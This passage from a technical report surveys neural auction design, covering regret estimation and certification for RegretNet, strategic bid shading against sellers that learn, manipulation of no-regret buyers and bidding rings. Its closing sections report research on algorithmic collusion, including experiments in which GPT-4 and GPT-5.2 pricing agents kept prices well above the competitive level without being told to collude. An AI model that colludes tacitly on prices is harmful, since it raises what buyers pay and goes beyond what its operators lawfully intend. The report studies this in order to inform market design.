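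Two quite different searches both found a regret of 0.00162 for RegretNet, which is encouraging. But the guided search used only 11 starting bids for RegretNet, compared with 251 for RegretFormer, and any search can only give a lower bound on the true regret.

Ivanov and colleagues checked whether RegretFormer earned more only because its search was worse at finding lies. They took the lies they had found against two other auction networks and tried them on RegretFormer. If these lies had gained more than the ones from RegretFormer's own search, that search must have missed something. With ten items, the lies from the other networks gained 0.00178 and those from its own search gained 0.00222, so RegretFormer passed this test. A second check, which trained one network to imitate another, gave a similar result.

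The first check can work. In another experiment, it showed that a competitor, EquivariantNet, earned high revenue because its regret was higher than its own search had estimated. But lies that exploit one auction's flaws may not work against another's, and all the borrowed lies came from the same kind of gradient search. As You and colleagues put it, such checks are necessary but not sufficient.

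### Finding the best lie exactly

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues had warned about these searches six years earlier, in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They replaced the gradient search with a method that proves how much a bidder can gain by lying at a given set of values. They first modified RegretNet so that its output is made up of straight-line pieces. Each unit in the modified network either passes its input on or gives zero, and a variable that equals 0 or 1 can record which. Finding the best lie then becomes an integer program, and solvers for such programs can rule out large groups of bids at once and prove that no better bid remains.

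Curry and colleagues compared this exact regret with the regret found by a 1,000-step gradient search in auctions with one or two bidders and two items. The search found between 53% and 84% of the exact figure. In one two-bidder auction, for example, it found an average regret of 0.006 for the first bidder, while the exact average was 0.011. The percentages are approximate because they used different random samples of bidders' values for the two averages, but the search clearly missed a substantial part of the regret even with only two items.

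Regret also varied widely with bidders' values. At most values a bidder gained very little by lying, but at a few the regret was around 0.1, roughly ten times the average. This matters if only some bidders can recognise those cases. Curry and colleagues give the example of school places in Boston, where some parents learned to misstate their preferences to their advantage and others didn't. The city eventually replaced the system with a truthful one, on grounds of fairness.

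Exact certificates take much longer to compute as auctions grow. Each certificate covers one bidder at one set of values. Computing one took an average of about 5 seconds with three bidders and two items, 72 seconds with three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. Those were the largest auctions in the paper, far short of the ten items in the later tests. The modified networks also had lower revenue and higher regret than the original RegretNet. Because the certificates cover only the values checked, the average regret over all possible values remains an estimate.

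### Auctions with no profitable lie

A designer can avoid the search for lies by allowing only truthful auctions. For a single buyer, Dütting and colleagues did this with a second network called RochetNet, which learns a menu of options and prices. The menu might offer the vase for 0.6, the lamp for 0.5 or both for 0.9, and the buyer receives whichever option gives her the highest payoff at her reported values. Her report doesn't affect the prices, so lying can't get her an option she prefers. RochetNet is truthful even before training, and with enough options it can come as close as desired to any truthful auction for one buyer.

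The method is harder to extend to several buyers, because two of them might choose the same lamp. Affine maximizer auctions avoid this by choosing a single outcome for everyone. They generalise the VCG mechanism, which picks the outcome with the highest total declared value. The auction gives each bidder $i$ a weight $w_i$ and each possible outcome $k$ a bonus $b_k$, then picks the outcome with the largest

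$$\sum_i w_i v_i(k) + b_k$$

Here $v_i(k)$ is bidder $i$'s declared value for outcome $k$. Each bidder pays the amount by which her presence lowers the part of this total that excludes her own value, divided by her weight.

Ana values a painting at $100 and her rival values it at $80. Suppose both weights are 1, and the outcome in which the seller keeps the painting has a bonus of $90. The total is $100 if Ana wins, $80 if her rival wins and $90 if nobody does, so Ana wins. Without her, the best total would have been $90, so she pays $90 instead of the $80 she would pay in Vickrey's auction. The bonus works as a minimum price. If Ana valued the painting at $85, it would remain unsold, a risk the seller takes for the higher price.

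As under VCG payments, Ana's payoff rises and falls with the total, so she can't gain by lying. Her weight doesn't change this, since it only rescales her payoff. The argument holds for any weights and bonuses, so a computer can adjust them to increase revenue without creating regret, and even a bidder with unlimited computing power would find no profitable lie.

Some truthful auctions don't take this form, however, and the best one may be among them. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, describe three goals: handling several bidders and items, being exactly truthful, and being able to represent the best auction. No design at the time achieved all three. RegretNet isn't exactly truthful, RochetNet can't handle multiple bidders, and affine maximizers aren't guaranteed to be able to represent the best auction. The paper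 widened the affine family by letting the computer learn lotteries as outcomes. One trained auction started with 2,048 possible outcomes but used only ten in a test on 100,000 sets of values, few enough for a person to read through.

The revenue given up for exact truthfulness can be small. With two bidders and two items, Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet's revenue of 0.878 with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier affine family, a difference of 1.8%. They thought it very unlikely that RegretNet's small regret explained the difference. The guided search gives them some support, since it found a regret of only 0.00026 for RegretNet in this case. But a seller's loss from a lie can be many times the bidder's gain, so part of the advantage may still disappear when bidders lie. RegretFormer under its tighter budget earned the same 0.862 as the affine auction, but its regret was 0.0183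 instead of zero.

In larger auctions, a simple truthful rule can be competitive too. Ivanov and colleagues report that selling ten items to three bidders, each item in its own Myerson auction (a design from 1981), earns 5.312. RegretNet earned 5.59 under their looser regret budget but only 5.02 under the tighter one, less than the Myerson auctions. They conclude that a seller who can't tolerate violations of truthfulness may do better with a classic auction.

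GemNet (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extends RochetNet's menus to several bidders. According to *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026), GemNet prevents two bidders from choosing the same item by adjusting the prices after training at a grid of possible bids. It then uses a limit on how quickly the network's output can change to cover the bids in between.

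Guo and colleagues check and repair the auction itself in their October 2026 paper. They study a single item whose value to one bidder gives information about its value to the others. Such an auction is truthful if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. They train a small network to choose the winner, then use integer programs to search for any case in which a winner would lose by bidding more. If none exists, the auction is exactly truthful for every possible bid, not just a sample. If the solver finds one, they can use it as a training example. When that isn't enough, they repair the auction by raising the winner's price above every bid at which she would have lost.

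Guo and colleagues apply the same method to a single-item version of RegretNet, which gives some idea of how much revenue it earns once it is exactly truthful. They compare revenue with a limit that no truthful auction can exceed. With two bidders, their own auctions fell short of the limit by 0.26% on average, RegretNet by 2.7%, and a second-price auction with the best minimum price by 4.2%. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87%, 2.8% and 2.4%, so the simple, hand-designed second-price auction beat RegretNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RegretNet, because Guo and colleagues did little to tune it and their method requires the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet needs only samples.

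Verifying each five-bidder RegretNet took 21 to 100 minutes. Guo and colleagues also extended their method to several identical items when each bidder wants only one. They haven't solved the case of bidders who want several different items, where the searches missed the most.

Even an exact certificate covers only the case in the definition of regret, where one bidder changes her bid in one auction and everyone else's bids stay the same. None of these tests would detect two bidders who agree to keep their bids low and share the savings, or a bidder who accepts a loss today because the seller will use her bids to set tomorrow's prices.

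## What happens when bidders plan ahead against a seller that learns from their bids?

An auction can be truthful every time it runs and still reward lying over a series of sales. Suppose a seller runs Vickrey's auction every day and uses the bids to choose the next day's reserve price, the minimum it will accept. A bidder who bids low today may lose an item she wanted, but she will face a lower reserve tomorrow, a gain that the auction's regret does not include.

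Sellers of online advertising are in this position because they sell to the same advertisers many thousands of times a day. Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* that a large body of research on how such sellers can learn the best auction from past bids assumes those bids were honest.

### What low bids do to the reserve price

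The seller's usual target is Myerson's auction, which earns the most from a single item when the seller knows how likely each bidder is to have each value. The auction converts each bid into a virtual value:

$$\psi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

Here $F(v)$ is the probability that the bidder's value is below $v$, and $f(v)$ is the density of values at $v$. The virtual value is roughly the seller's gain from selling to a bidder with value $v$, minus the discount that bidders with higher values could then get by imitating her. The seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if all the virtual values are negative. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

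Suppose Ana and one rival bid for thousands of advertising slots, and each slot is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1 to each of them. A bidder who values a slot at $v$ dollars then has a virtual value of $2v - 1$, which is negative below 50 cents, so Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a 50-cent reserve. If both bid honestly, Ana makes about 8.3 cents per slot on average.

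Now suppose Ana multiplies all her bids by some number $\alpha$ below 1 while the seller is learning, and keeps doing so afterwards. Economists call this shading. The seller sees bids spread evenly between 0 and $\alpha$, takes them for her values, and sets her reserve at $\alpha/2$. She still clears the reserve whenever a slot is worth more than 50 cents to her, but she pays less. Working through the cases gives her average payoff per slot:

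$$U(\alpha) = \frac{3}{16} - \frac{\alpha}{48} - \frac{\alpha^2}{12}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is 1/12, and it rises steadily as $\alpha$ falls. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, Ana wins only if the slot is worth more than 50 cents to her and less than 50 cents to her rival, which happens a quarter of the time. These slots are worth 75 cents to her on average and cost her almost nothing, so she makes an average of about 3/16 of a dollar, or 18.75 cents, per auction.

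In *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021) describe this as "almost doubling the payoff", a phrase from Abeille and colleagues. The gain is actually more than double, since 3/16 is 2.25 times 1/12. In an experiment with a learned version of Myerson's auction, Nedelec and colleagues measured a rise from 0.083 to 0.169, which is about double. The formula gives 0.169 when $\alpha$ is about 0.36, so their trained bidder probably stopped short of the most extreme shading.

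The seller loses more than Ana gains. Its revenue falls by 16.7 cents per slot, from 41.7 cents to 25. Ana gets 10.4 cents of that, and her honest rival gets 4.2 because Ana no longer competes for the slots he values above 50 cents. The remaining 2.1 cents are lost because the slots go less often to the bidder who values them most.

These figures ignore what shading costs Ana while the seller is learning. Suppose the seller learns from second-price auctions with no reserve, which make up half of all the auctions. Bids near zero would then lose her almost every slot in that half. Her best multiplier is 0.625, which earns her 14.3 cents per slot over both halves, compared with 12.5 cents from bidding honestly. A longer learning stage shrinks the gain but never removes it. In a second-price auction, a slightly low bid loses only slots on which she would have made almost nothing, so a little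 shading costs her very little and still lowers her later prices.

### More bidders, and more strategic bidders

Bidders gain less from shading when more of them compete, because the reserve affects the price only when no rival has bid much, and that becomes rarer. Against four rivals, Ana would still gain from moderate shading, but bids near zero would earn her less than honest ones, 2.3 cents per slot instead of 3.0. She would win only when all four rivals valued the slot below 50 cents.

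The table shows what Nedelec and colleagues measured with one strategic bidder and honest rivals. For "scaled" bids, the strategic bidder multiplies every bid by the same number. For "thresholded" bids, she follows a rule that gives her low bids a virtual value near zero, so the reserve price hardly excludes her.

| Bidders | Her payoff: honest | scaled | thresholded | Revenue: honest | scaled | thresholded | Revenue with no reserve |
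|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.181 | 0.417 | 0.304 | 0.368 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.612 | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the revenue from an ordinary second-price auction, which doesn't learn from bids, so bidders have no reason to lie. With three or four bidders, one strategic bidder is enough to make the learned auction earn less than that. With two, the result depends on how the strategic bidder shades her bids. Both she and the seller do better when she thresholds her bids than when she scales them, so their interests aren't directly opposed.

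When every bidder shades, the seller loses the whole benefit of its reserve. Abeille and colleagues found an equilibrium for bidders with the same distribution of values, in which each makes as much on average as in an auction with no reserve. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, a bidder with value $v$ bids $(1+v)/4$. The seller then sees bids spread evenly between 25 and 50 cents. The best reserve for such bids is 25 cents, which every bid meets. Each bidder makes an average of 16.7 cents per slot instead of 8.3, and the seller's average revenue falls from 41.7 cents to 33.3. Bidders bid 25 cents even for a worthless slot, and some winners pay more than their slot is worth, but lower prices on valuable slots make up for these losses.

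The seller in these calculations naively treats shaded bids as truthful. Abeille and colleagues conclude that both sides would be better off with simple first-price auctions without reserve prices, or at least with reserve prices that are the same for everyone and don't depend on bids.

### An attack on auctions designed by neural networks

The same approach works on RegretNet, the learned auction for several items. Nedelec and colleagues had a seller train RegretNet on the bids it received. One bidder was strategic and the others were honest. The strategic bidder didn't know how the seller chose its auction. She tried a range of multipliers for her bids, saw what she earned in the auction the seller then trained, and shifted her range towards the multipliers that earned her the most. She did this for 150 rounds of 12 trials each, while the seller retrained every third round.

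With two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, her payoff rose from 0.149 to 0.306. The paper's introduction gives this gain as 54%, but the detailed results list 108% for two bidders and 54% for three, where her payoff rose from 0.096 to 0.148. The figure in the introduction is probably for the wrong case. When values followed an exponential distribution, the gains were only 13% with two bidders and 18% with three.

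Nedelec and colleagues caution that such attacks don't necessarily reduce the seller's revenue, though it fell in all of their own multi-item tests. It fell by 21% with two bidders and values between 0 and 1, but by only 0.1% with three bidders and exponential values. After the 21% fall, RegretNet earned 0.696, slightly more than the 0.666 the seller could get by selling each item in a second-price auction with no reserve. With three bidders and values between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.985 under attack, less than the 1.000 from the second-price auctions.

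The payoffs cover only the auctions after training, so they leave out what the bidder loses before then. On the other hand, she used one of the simplest possible strategies, and a more flexible one might have gained her more.

The seller's most direct defence is to stop a bidder's own bids from affecting her future terms. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen recommend this in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* as a general approach for designers who deal with the same agent repeatedly. Their designer learns from events the agent doesn't control and ignores the agent's past responses. In an auction, the seller could set Ana's reserve using only the other bidders' bids. Nedelec and colleagues object that this requires bidders to have similar values. If Ana is the one large advertiser among many small ones, the others' bids reveal little about what she would pay, and her reserve matters most to the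 seller.

### How patient does the buyer have to be?

Many advertising auctions have only one bidder, so the seller can learn only by offering a price and seeing whether the buyer accepts. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, asked how much such a seller can learn from a buyer who knows that it is learning. If the buyer refuses every price above one cent, any ordinary learning algorithm will identify one cent as the best price. The algorithm has performed well by the usual measure, because no other fixed price would have earned more given what the buyer accepted and refused.

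They therefore measured the seller's loss against what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. The loss depends on how much the buyer cares about the future. If a dollar of profit in the next round is worth $\gamma$ dollars to her now, the total weight she puts on $T$ rounds is

$$T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$$

This never exceeds 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, however many rounds there are, but it equals $T$ when she is fully patient ($\gamma = 1$).

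Amin and colleagues proved that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the seller loses at least $T_\gamma/12$, where 1 is the highest possible value of the item. If the buyer is fully patient, this bound is $T/12$, so the average loss per round stays at or above 1/12 however much data the seller collects. A patient buyer can accept and refuse offers exactly as a buyer with a lower value would. The entire series is then equivalent to one sale to a buyer of unknown value, and no rule for a single sale can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer.

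A seller can exploit a buyer's impatience. One algorithm starts the price at 1 and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal. A buyer who refuses gives up a purchase now for a slightly lower price later, so an impatient buyer soon accepts. Suppose there are a million rounds and the item is always worth 0.5 to the buyer, so the seller could collect at most 500,000. The algorithm's bound limits the seller's loss relative to that maximum to about 20,700 when the buyer's discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and to about 200,700 when she is more patient and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At 0.999 the bound exceeds 500,000, so it no longer guarantees the seller any revenue.

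Later algorithms do much better against impatient buyers. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) introduced one that deters the buyer from refusing prices below her value. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best algorithms for a buyer with a fixed value keep the loss to the order of $\log\log T$ for any $\gamma$ below 1. The $\log\log T$ term rises only from about 1.9 at a thousand rounds to 3.0 at a billion. But the constant multiplying it has to grow as the buyer becomes more patient, and at $\gamma = 1$ the loss is again proportional to $T$.

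A buyer's patience depends partly on its preferences and circumstances. An advertiser promoting a film wants to reach people before it opens, however capable its bidding software is. But a buyer who can't foresee how refusing to buy today will affect next week's price behaves like one who doesn't care about next week, and better software can remove that limitation.

### When foresight helps the seller

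Planning ahead by a buyer can sometimes help the seller. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting where the seller already knows the buyer's average value, and the value changes at random from round to round. The seller can then charge her in one round for the next round's item. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a buyer who looks one round ahead will pay up to 0.5 for that item, its average value to her. The best fixed price would earn an average of only 0.25 per round. A buyer who considers only the present round won't pay for the next round's item, so a seller who offers nothing else earns nothing from her.

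The seller may not know whether a buyer looks ahead, so Agrawal and colleagues designed a single mechanism for both kinds of buyer. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, it collects at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the full average value from a buyer who looks ahead by any number of rounds, and at least $\epsilon/2$ of the best fixed-price revenue from a buyer who doesn't look ahead. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the same values, that is at least 0.4 per round from the first buyer and 0.025 from the second. They also proved that some trade-off is unavoidable. For at least one distribution of values, a mechanism of the type they study that collects a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best fixed-price revenue from buyers who don't look ahead can collect at most a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of the full value from buyers who do.

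### Selling to a buyer that learns by trial and error

Many bidders let a program set their bids by repeating whatever has worked. Computer scientists call such a program a no-regret learner if, over many rounds, it does about as well per round as it would have done by placing the best single bid every round. ("Regret" here is measured over past rounds; elsewhere in this report it means the gain from lying.) *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites research finding that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing largely fits this description.

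A seller can provably take almost the entire value of the item from the simplest bidding programs that learn from past results, which nearly always choose the bid with the best total record so far. Several standard algorithms work this way. The seller draws them in with free items and then overcharges them.

In their example, an item is worth 25 cents half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time. The average is 50 cents, and the best fixed price earns 25 cents per round. Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. For the first 600, a bid of $1 gets the item free, and for the last 600 it costs $1. The program keeps a separate record for each value:

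- When the item is worth $1, it always bids, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When the item is worth 50 cents, it gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. Its record stays positive until the very end, so it keeps bidding.
- When the item is worth 25 cents, it gains 25 cents each time at first and then loses 75 cents, so the record reaches zero at round 800 and it stops.

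The seller collects $200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the program always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The total is $400, while the best fixed price earns $300. The seller can get close to the full $600 by adding more options and timing them carefully, and the same schedule works for any distribution of values.

The seller loses this power against a somewhat better learner. At a value of 50 cents, the program would have done better by acting as it did at 25 cents and stopping at round 800. Braverman and colleagues modified a standard algorithm so that, at each value, it also does nearly as well as if it had acted as it does at any lower value. Against this learner, no seller strategy earns appreciably more than charging the best fixed price. A smaller improvement gives partial protection. If a simple learner never bids more than the item is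 worth, the seller can collect at most about $350 in the example.

A seller who kept the original schedule could do much worse than with a fixed price. A buyer who knew the schedule would take the 600 free items, then buy only when the item was worth $1 to her, if at all. The seller would collect at most $150, half of what the fixed price brings in. The prices in the schedule don't depend on her bids, so she gains purely by foreseeing them. Ignoring an agent's past behaviour, as Camara and colleagues recommend, prevents the agent from manipulating future terms, but it doesn't protect a schedule whose revenue depends on the agent's lack of foresight.

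### Bidders who reason to different depths

Bidders can also differ in how far they think through one another's reasoning. In the level-k model, a level-0 bidder acts on instinct, perhaps by bidding honestly or at random. A level-1 bidder assumes the others are level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 bidder does the same assuming the others are level-1, and so on. Experiments suggest that the model often describes inexperienced people better than the standard assumption that everyone predicts everyone else correctly.

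A designer who knew how many steps of reasoning the bidders use could exploit this. de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, mention an "exotic auction" by Vincent Crawford and co-authors that can raise as much revenue as the seller likes if both bidders reason to an odd depth, but raises nothing otherwise. One extra step of reasoning by just one of those bidders would therefore reduce the seller's revenue to zero.

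de Clippel and colleagues asked what a designer can achieve if the design has to produce the same intended outcome for every mixture of levels from 1 up to some maximum of at least 2. They proved that the outcome must then satisfy ordinary Bayesian incentive compatibility, with honesty best on average. Honesty must even be strictly better than any lie that could change the outcome. The designer gains no extra freedom from the agents' limited reasoning, even if it can also choose how level-0 agents behave.

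de Clippel and colleagues need only a level-2 agent for the proof. She believes that the others are at level 1. Because the design works for that mixture, acting according to her true preferences brings her the outcome that the designer intends for them. If she acted as someone with different preferences would, she would get the outcome intended for that person. She has chosen her best response, so she can't prefer the second outcome to the first, and that is the condition for honesty to be optimal. The argument fails if the designer knows that everyone is at level 1, because those agents respond to instinctive behaviour, which need not produce the intended outcome.

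The converse also holds. If an outcome satisfies the strict condition and level-0 agents are honest, asking everyone for their preferences works at every depth of reasoning. In the half-price auction, for example, the winner pays half of her bid, and honesty is the only best response to an honest rival. A level-1 bidder is therefore honest, and so are bidders at level 2 and above.

*Mechanism design with level-k types* reaches a more permissive result when a buyer and a seller bargain over one item: a mechanism can always ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, even if the designer is unsure what they believe about each other's depth of reasoning. The results probably differ because de Clippel and colleagues require a single outcome, including the price, while efficient trade only determines who gets the item, so the price can vary with the traders'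 depth of reasoning.

Neither result covers an agent with better information about its rivals. Level-k bidders know only the probability of each value a rival might have, no matter how deeply they reason. A design that is safe at every depth of reasoning can still fail against a bidder who forecasts a rival's exact bid, as Ana did in the half-price auction.

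## Do more capable agents collude, and which designs does collusion break?

Regret measures only what a bidder can gain by lying alone, so an auction can have zero regret and still lose most of its revenue when two bidders cooperate.

Suppose a painting is worth $10 to Ana and $9 to Ben, and the seller runs a second-price auction with a reserve price of $2. If both bid honestly, Ana wins, pays $9 and gains $1. Neither can do better by changing only their own bid. But if Ben bids zero, Ana pays only the $2 reserve and gains $8. Ben loses nothing, because he wasn't going to win, and Ana can give him a share of the extra $7.

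The definition of regret extends easily to a group of agents $C$:

$$\text{regret}_C(d) = \max_{s_C} \sum_{i \in C} \big[u_i(s_C, s^*_{-C}; d) - u_i(s^*; d)\big]$$

Here $s_C$ is a joint plan for the group, and everyone outside the group sticks to the intended behaviour $s^*$. In the example, regret is zero for Ana and Ben individually but $7 for the pair. Joint lies are also harder to search for than single ones. In the ten-item auctions, one bidder had $10^{30}$ possible bids to try, so a pair would have $10^{60}$.

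Economists call a group like Ana and Ben a bidding ring. Second-price auctions suit rings because members gain nothing by breaking the agreement. Ana still bids $10, so if Ben outbids her, he pays $10 for a painting worth $9 to him. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, Ana has to bid low to benefit from the agreement. If she bids $2, Ben can break his promise and win the painting with a bid of $3.

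### Two losing bidders who win for nothing

The VCG mechanism, the extension of Vickrey's auction to several items, can be even more vulnerable. It charges each winner $i$ the amount by which her presence reduces the value that the others receive:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

Here $x^*$ is the allocation with the highest total declared value, and the first term is the most value the others could have had without her. No bidder can gain by lying alone, but Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that even bidders who would have lost can profit by lying together.

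In their example, a government sells two radio licences. One large company wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Two smaller companies want one licence each and would each pay $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins both licences and pays $1 billion. If each small company instead bids $2 billion for a single licence, they outbid the large company and win. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total declared value the other bidders receive. That total is $2 billion whether or not a given small company takes part, so both small companies pay nothing. The government loses $1 billion in revenue, and the licences go to companies that value them at half as much as the large company does.

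Neither small company could have done this alone. If only one exaggerated, it would pay $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion.

Ausubel and Milgrom trace the problem to the large company wanting both licences or nothing. If it valued each licence separately at $1 billion, the two small companies would have to pay $1 billion each and would lose money. When every bidder regards the items as substitutes in this way, losing bidders can't profit by lying together. But that condition doesn't stop an ordinary ring like Ana and Ben's, which includes the winner. Neither kind of ring could manipulate a posted price, because it doesn't depend on any bid.

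### Learning to keep prices high

These examples involve explicit collusion, in which the parties agree on a plan. Collusion can also be tacit, with each party only watching what the others do and responding. Tacit collusion doesn't require communication, but it requires repeated dealings and some way to notice when a rival stops cooperating.

Most of the evidence on tacit collusion between programs comes from pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation, where the situation here is what the sellers charged recently. After each period, it moves the entry for the price it has just charged part of the way towards

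$$\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it earned, $\delta$ is the weight it puts on the next period, and the last term is its best estimate for the situation $s'$ that follows. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

The programs charged somewhat less than a monopolist would but far more than competing sellers should. They had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices back to the earlier level. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

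Such a threat works because a seller can lose more in a price war than it gains by undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives benchmarks for the same market, where each unit costs 1 to produce. If each seller considers only the current period, each charges 1.47 and earns 22.29. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. A seller who undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn about 41 for one period, a gain of roughly 7, but loses 11.46 in each period of competitive prices that follows. One such period is enough to deter a seller who values next period's profit at about 64% or more of today's, and a permanent price war would deter one who values it at only 39%.

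Collusion therefore depends on the least patient seller. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes this point by modeling language-model sellers that differ in patience. The impatient seller has more reason to undercut, so high prices are harder to sustain. Most experiments use identical sellers, whereas real markets mix sellers with different programs and owners.

### High prices from poor learning

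High prices don't prove collusion, because programs can also charge too much by failing to find a better price. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve the word for sellers who reward high prices and punish low ones. They cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose quantities instead of prices. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future still restricted output, and did so more than far-sighted firms. Such firms can't be punishing each other, so the high prices probably came from poor learning.

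The cause of high prices matters to a designer because better agents should compete away high prices that result from poor learning, but may more reliably sustain those that result from credible threats.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied a case that looks more like poor learning. In each of 1,000 runs, two Q-learning bidders, each valuing the item at 1, competed in a million auctions. The bidders had no record of who had won earlier auctions. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid close to their value, as theory predicts. In first-price auctions, where theory predicts the same revenue, the average bid fell to 0.24.

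The difference comes from what happens after one bidder tries a higher bid. Suppose both bid 0.20 and one tries 0.60. In a first-price auction, the winner soon learns to win by as little as possible, so it lowers its bid towards 0.25. The loser tries other bids, and the two are likely to end up at the same low bid again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower it.

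Neither bidder is responding well to the other. If both bid 0.25, each wins half the time and makes 0.375 on average. A bid of 0.30 would win every time and make 0.70. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that the seller could restore competition by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, as Google did when it moved to first-price auctions. A bidder can then work out what each of its other possible bids would have earned, so it no longer treats a low bid as profitable after its rival has started bidding higher.

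So only first-price auctions were vulnerable to these simple learners. Second-price auctions are more vulnerable to explicit rings, because Ben can profitably betray Ana only when the winner pays her own bid. A seller who tested both formats on Q-learning bidders would choose the second-price auction, and would then be more exposed to bidders who can talk to each other. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) adds that the low first-price revenue appeared with specific versions of Q-learning and identical bidders, so even the result for simple learners may not generalize.

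### Do deep learners collude less?

If much apparent collusion were due to poor learning, stronger algorithms should set lower prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found roughly this pattern when comparing table-based Q-learning with two deep methods: DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, and PPO, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. DQN and PPO generally settled on lower prices than Q-learning, closer to the competitive level. High prices tended to be even less likely when the two were paired.

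Other experiments produced conflicting results. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one variant of PPO was the only algorithm that ever reached competitive prices in the standard market. The others, including DQN, either colluded every time or settled on different prices from each other. The paper attributes much of the variation to how algorithms explore. Methods that learn only from their current behaviour, such as PPO, colluded less than methods that also reuse old experience. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that a more recent deep method, soft actor-critic, reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes research in which DQN also sped up the move to collusive prices.

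Economists have also disputed how much exploration explains apparent collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues maintain that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion. They were responding to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose algorithms explored mechanically instead.

The largest recent comparison of pricing algorithms is in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). Its sellers offer identical products, so the cheaper one makes every sale. The study tested every pairing of seven standard algorithms, including each with itself, and ran each of the 28 markets for ten million periods. Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 of them. PPO, which explicitly maximises long-run reward, reached that level in five of its seven markets. In the most striking exception, two copies of UCB, an algorithm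 that favours prices whose profits are still uncertain, kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. UCB stores only an average profit and an uncertainty allowance for each price, so it has no strategy for punishing a rival.

In these results, better learners don't consistently collude more or less. Better learning removes high prices that exist only because no seller has noticed that a price cut would be profitable. It can also help sellers find strategies that make price cuts unprofitable. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the exploration method and the opponent as much as on the strength of the algorithm.

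### Language models as sellers and bidders

The main practical objection to the earlier experiments was that the programs learned too slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods, and at one price change a day, 300,000 periods would take more than 800 years. Language models start with knowledge of markets, and Fish and colleagues found that these models raised prices within 300 periods.

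Their agents used GPT-4 and received the last 100 periods of prices, along with their own sales and profits. Each agent also wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times, one emphasising long-run profit and the other mentioning that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the long-run profit prompt led to profits close to those of a monopoly.

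In February 2026 they repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentioning lower prices | 1.689 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, same prompt, told to prefer earlier profits | 1.685 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt emphasising long-run profit | 1.79 | 27.19 |
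| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

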